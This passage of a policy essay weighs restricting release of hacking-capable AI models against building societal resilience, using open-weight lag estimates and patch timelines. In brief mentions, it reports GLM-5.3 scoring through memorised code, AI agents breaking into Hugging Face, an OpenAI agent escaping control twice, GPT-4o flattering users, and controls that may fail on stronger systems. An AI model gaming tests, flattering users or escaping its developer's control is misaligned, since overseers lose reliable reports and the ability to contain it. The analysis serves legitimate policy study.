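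The company that first built the capability benefits from the same savings. If it still spends $900 million after three years, it can build a model that would have cost over $24 billion by the original methods. When criminals get the old capability, defenders should therefore have access to a stronger one. Toner expects this to help only to some extent. A stronger model can find the flaws that a weaker one would exploit, but hospitals still have to install the patches, and manufacturers still have to turn vaccine designs into doses.

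Falling costs matter less to a government that only wants to track the most advanced models, because it can watch the few companies that own giant computing centres. But a government that wants to keep a particular capability from everyone has to watch more people every year as costs fall. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in the soil put anyone with a large enough plot of land under suspicion.

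### How long the buffer lasts

Researchers usually estimate the buffer by counting the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had completed, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, the institute had measured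 a lag of six to ten months.

Other estimates differ, even for the same model. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability, while the British institute put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that the choice of tests greatly affects such results. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the true buffer may be longer than four months.

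GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is the most useful case because testers have compared it with Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained it to find flaws. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of six could easily be chance. By that test, the buffer for exploit-writing lasted about four months, less than the six to twelve Anthropic had expected.

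Epoch AI's hacking index gives a longer estimate, placing GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which predate Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 also seems weaker at long attacks. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The buffer may therefore be over for writing single exploits but not for carrying out a whole attack.

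Memorised code makes these scores harder to interpret. In another of Irregular's tests, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs reviewed. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what the testers changed, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. Closed models also recall code from training, so it's unclear whether this makes the lag look longer or shorter.

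A cheap model can also be dangerous before it matches the most capable ones. In the British tests, one long attack attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success with Opus and a 2% chance with DeepSeek, an attacker could spend the same $85 on 71 DeepSeek attempts and have a 76% chance that at least one would succeed. These success rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody detects the earlier ones. But it shows why defenders should not wait until an open model's score matches a closed model's.

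Some improvements come with no buffer. Toner worries that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep says the software around the model, which directs it to the parts of a program worth attacking, made a bigger difference in his company's tests than the choice of model. Anyone can add such software to an open-weight model years after its release.

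### Subtracting the buffer from the time defences take

If defenders need more time than the buffer provides, counting both from the capability's first appearance, society is exposed for the difference. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying wide release and by forecasting capabilities so that work can begin before they exist. By this calculation, starting work three months early reduces exposure as much as delaying release by three months.

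The table applies buffers of four and seven months to defences from earlier cases.

| Defence | Start | Finish | T | Exposed if B is 4 months | Exposed if B is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches for open-source flaws reported under Glasswing | April 2026 | Unfinished in November 2026 | 7 months so far | 3 months so far | None so far |
| Price bands for shares, up to approval | May 2010 | May 2012 | 24 months | 20 months | 17 months |
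| Price bands, up to the repair of their worst fault | May 2010 | July 2016 | 74 months | 70 months | 67 months |
| US rules on DNA screening | April 2024 | October 2027 | 42 months | 38 months | 35 months |

These intervals are only roughly comparable. The price-band intervals start at a crash, after the harm had happened, and no rival was about to copy anything. Those rows show how long regulators took to make and correct a rule, even with complete records of what had gone wrong. The DNA figure runs from the first federal framework to full enforcement of its replacement, and a change of president added to the delay. Many suppliers were screening orders in the meantime, so society was never wholly exposed, but the finished rules still won't cover privately funded buyers. Glasswing consists of thousands of separate repairs, and maintainers had finished about 12% of those reported to them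 by early November.

Buffer lengths are also less certain outside hacking. The British institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its tests, and nobody has comparably measured how far open models trail in helping novices with biology. Still, Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer for helping novices had already begun, and the American screening rules take full effect more than two years later. That buffer would have to be several times longer than the one in hacking for the rules to take full effect before it ended.

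Defenders may have only days before attackers exploit a flaw that has already been fixed. Developers of open-source software often publish a repair in their code before users receive the update, and attackers can work backwards from the repair to the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such repairs to build working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the attacks needed only one click from the user. Developers could reduce this danger without restricting anybody by sending repairs to users sooner after publishing them.

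### Restricting release or building resilience

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint. If one company publishes a capable model, or one discovery makes training much cheaper, the protection ends for everybody at once. They also cite the American government's attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s. Officials limited its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but courts and later officials rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience first, since restrictions on AI can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months.

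The measured lags support the number of months Kapoor and Narayanan give, but the value of those months depends on the defence. Four months is about a tenth of the time the DNA rules will have taken, but it may be all a large software company needs to repair its most dangerous flaws. A temporary limit on release is therefore easiest to justify when defenders can finish the work quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early testing can give defenders useful time.

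They admit that their own proposal also has a weakness. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies all to act, and they think the American federal government is bad at organising this. Their preferred measures may therefore have the longest T. They suspect this difficulty is partly why restrictions look attractive, since a president can impose them alone.

One advantage of building defences is that the resilience lasts. Suppose 100 hospitals replace their vulnerable systems at a steady rate and finish after 24 months, but the buffer lasts 6 months. A hospital-month is one month in which one hospital remains unprotected after the capability has spread.

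| | Months to protect all 100 hospitals | Buffer in months | Hospital-months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 24 | 6 | 675 |
| Release delayed by 6 months | 24 | 12 | 300 |
| Work finished 6 months sooner | 18 | 6 | 400 |
| Both | 18 | 12 | 100 |

For a single capability, the delay does more good than the faster work. But if a second capability followed that needed just as much work and nobody delayed it, hospitals that had learned to work faster would accumulate 800 hospital-months of exposure over the two capabilities, compared with 975 for hospitals that relied on the one delay. Doing both is better still, and is consistent with the argument for resilience.

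Thompson puts more weight on dangers that nobody foresees, and Kapoor and Narayanan read him as favouring limits on release for that reason. Markus Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, also expect restrictions on some capabilities to become increasingly necessary. A surprise lengthens exposure because defenders start late. If repairs take six months and the buffer lasts five, society is exposed for one month, but this rises to four months if nobody notices the danger for the first three.

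A delay helps with surprises only if someone uses it to look for them. Anthropic's partners were searching for flaws while the public waited, but a model that nobody outside the company can test may hold as many surprises at the end of the delay as at the start. Wide use can also reveal a fault that testers missed, as it did within days when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. Surprises can also come before any release, as when agents broke into Hugging Face. The possibility of surprise is a good argument for releasing models in stages, with outsiders testing them at each stage, but a weaker one for keeping a model from the public indefinitely.

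The dispute over open-weight models is partly about how quickly different defenders can move. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated and says companies should not release dangerous capabilities openly. He says hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week. His argument is the better one for most organisations, because they don't have engineers who could put a new model to work during an attack, as Hugging Face does.

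Restrictions can also fall on the wrong models. The White House's voluntary framework covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones. If so, nobody is reviewing the models that developers can't withdraw, while officials review those whose developers can still watch for abuse and close accounts. Lawfare accepts that some government review will probably be necessary but criticises licensing with unknown standards and contested legal authority, under which approval may depend on good relations with officials. It adds that release rules miss dangers from models that companies use only internally.

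Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing, and Axios reports that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Two weeks is enough to repair a few urgent flaws but not to protect a hospital. Irregular later found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

### If the first failure is the last

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a halt, have a reason to reject this way of comparing policies. Subtracting B from T treats exposure as something society can survive and learn from. If the first failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Regulators found the worst fault in price bands only during a real panic, five years after the crash. Yudkowsky and Soares think that learning from failure in this way will be impossible with a superhuman system.

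The danger also accumulates. Suppose each new capability brings a period of exposure with a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 18% after 20 such periods and nearly 40% after 50. After a recoverable disaster, people could fix what went wrong, and the 1% should fall. When disasters are irreversible, people can learn only from near misses and tests.

Measured lags are of little use in assessing the failure that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. A system that escapes its developer's control can do harm before anyone else has a copy, so the buffer could be zero. Toner agrees that her proposal doesn't cover this danger. She is less optimistic about adapting to machines more capable than people, because societies have long experience of criminals with better tools but none of such machines. She also doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats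 arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

This leaves open whether the first serious failure would be irreversible. The failures of 2026 were recoverable, and companies used them to improve their controls, which supports the view that warnings will come first. But an OpenAI agent got out again in September, after weeks of repairs, and controls that contain a weaker system may not contain a stronger one. The irreversibility argument is strong if the first serious failure would be irreversible, but neither the open-weight lag nor the time it takes to patch software is evidence that it would be.

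It also has some force for pandemics. Society would probably survive an engineered outbreak, but the deaths would be irreversible. Rules on DNA orders that took years to write would come far too late if governments started on them only after the first attack.

### Measuring readiness

Companies publish dozens of scores for a new model, but governments know much less about whether hospitals or water utilities could withstand an attack that used it. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to assess a whole country. They sort indicators into three categories:

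- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as reliance on digital services or an unhealthy population.
- Coping capacity covers what is available in the immediate aftermath of a shock, such as emergency services, stocks of medicines and security specialists. The authors also put the rate at which organisations install patches here.
- Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce danger over the longer term, such as security standards for essential services or the screening of DNA orders.

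Gandhi and colleagues tested this on Australia using public data. They identified several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and better security practices across government. They did not attempt an overall score. They also found it hard to judge whether a country's resilience is adequate when nobody has defined the ideal or scored other countries for comparison. There was a detailed international index for health emergencies but no equally useful one for cybersecurity, and some of the data were out of date.

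They call the framework a preliminary input to wider assessments, and experience with health indexes supports that caution. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which they used for Australia, ranked the United States first for preparedness, but more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. Counting plans and laboratories is easier than predicting whether officials will use them well.

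A snapshot also can't show whether defences will be ready before the buffer ends. Officials need to measure readiness in months, the same unit as the lag. Each quarter, they could record how long it takes 90% of hospitals to install a critical patch. If that takes nine months and open models trail by six, the last tenth of hospitals will be exposed for at least three months. Surprise drills would provide better evidence than questionnaires, since a hospital may report a recovery plan it has never tested.

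### Rules that change with the evidence

In an if-then commitment, a company or government decides in advance what evidence would make it act and what it would then do. For example, if a model can help a novice make a known virus, its developer will not release it without specified safeguards. This ought to appeal to both sides of the dispute, because vague fears don't trigger restrictions and the response is decided before the danger appears.

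Leading AI companies have included such commitments in their safety policies since 2023. The promises to add safeguards have had some effect. In 2025, for example, companies strengthened their precautions on biology without waiting for proof that their models helped novices. This is sensible when the models in a trial may be out of date before the results appear.

The promise to stop has fared worse. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change shows why a commitment that one company makes alone is weak. If rivals are close behind, pausing badly hurts that company and may hardly delay the capability's arrival. The pauses in training later that year followed actual break-ins, and OpenAI decided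 for itself when to restart.

Commitments can also specify when a restriction ends. In 2026 the American government used an export control directive to limit access to the latest versions of Mythos, then lifted the directive. A better rule would state from the start when it would be lifted. For instance, a limit on a closed model's ability to write exploits could lapse once independent tests show that an open-weight model can write them equally well, because the limit would then mostly burden honest users. The rule would have to name the test as well as the score, since GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's trial but not on Epoch AI's index.

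Governments could also measure how ready defenders are and use the results to tighten a limit in the same way. If hospitals took longer to install critical patches than open models took to catch up, developers would restrict the next model to vetted defenders for a few extra weeks. However, badly run hospitals could then delay everyone else's access, so the extension would need a fixed end date.
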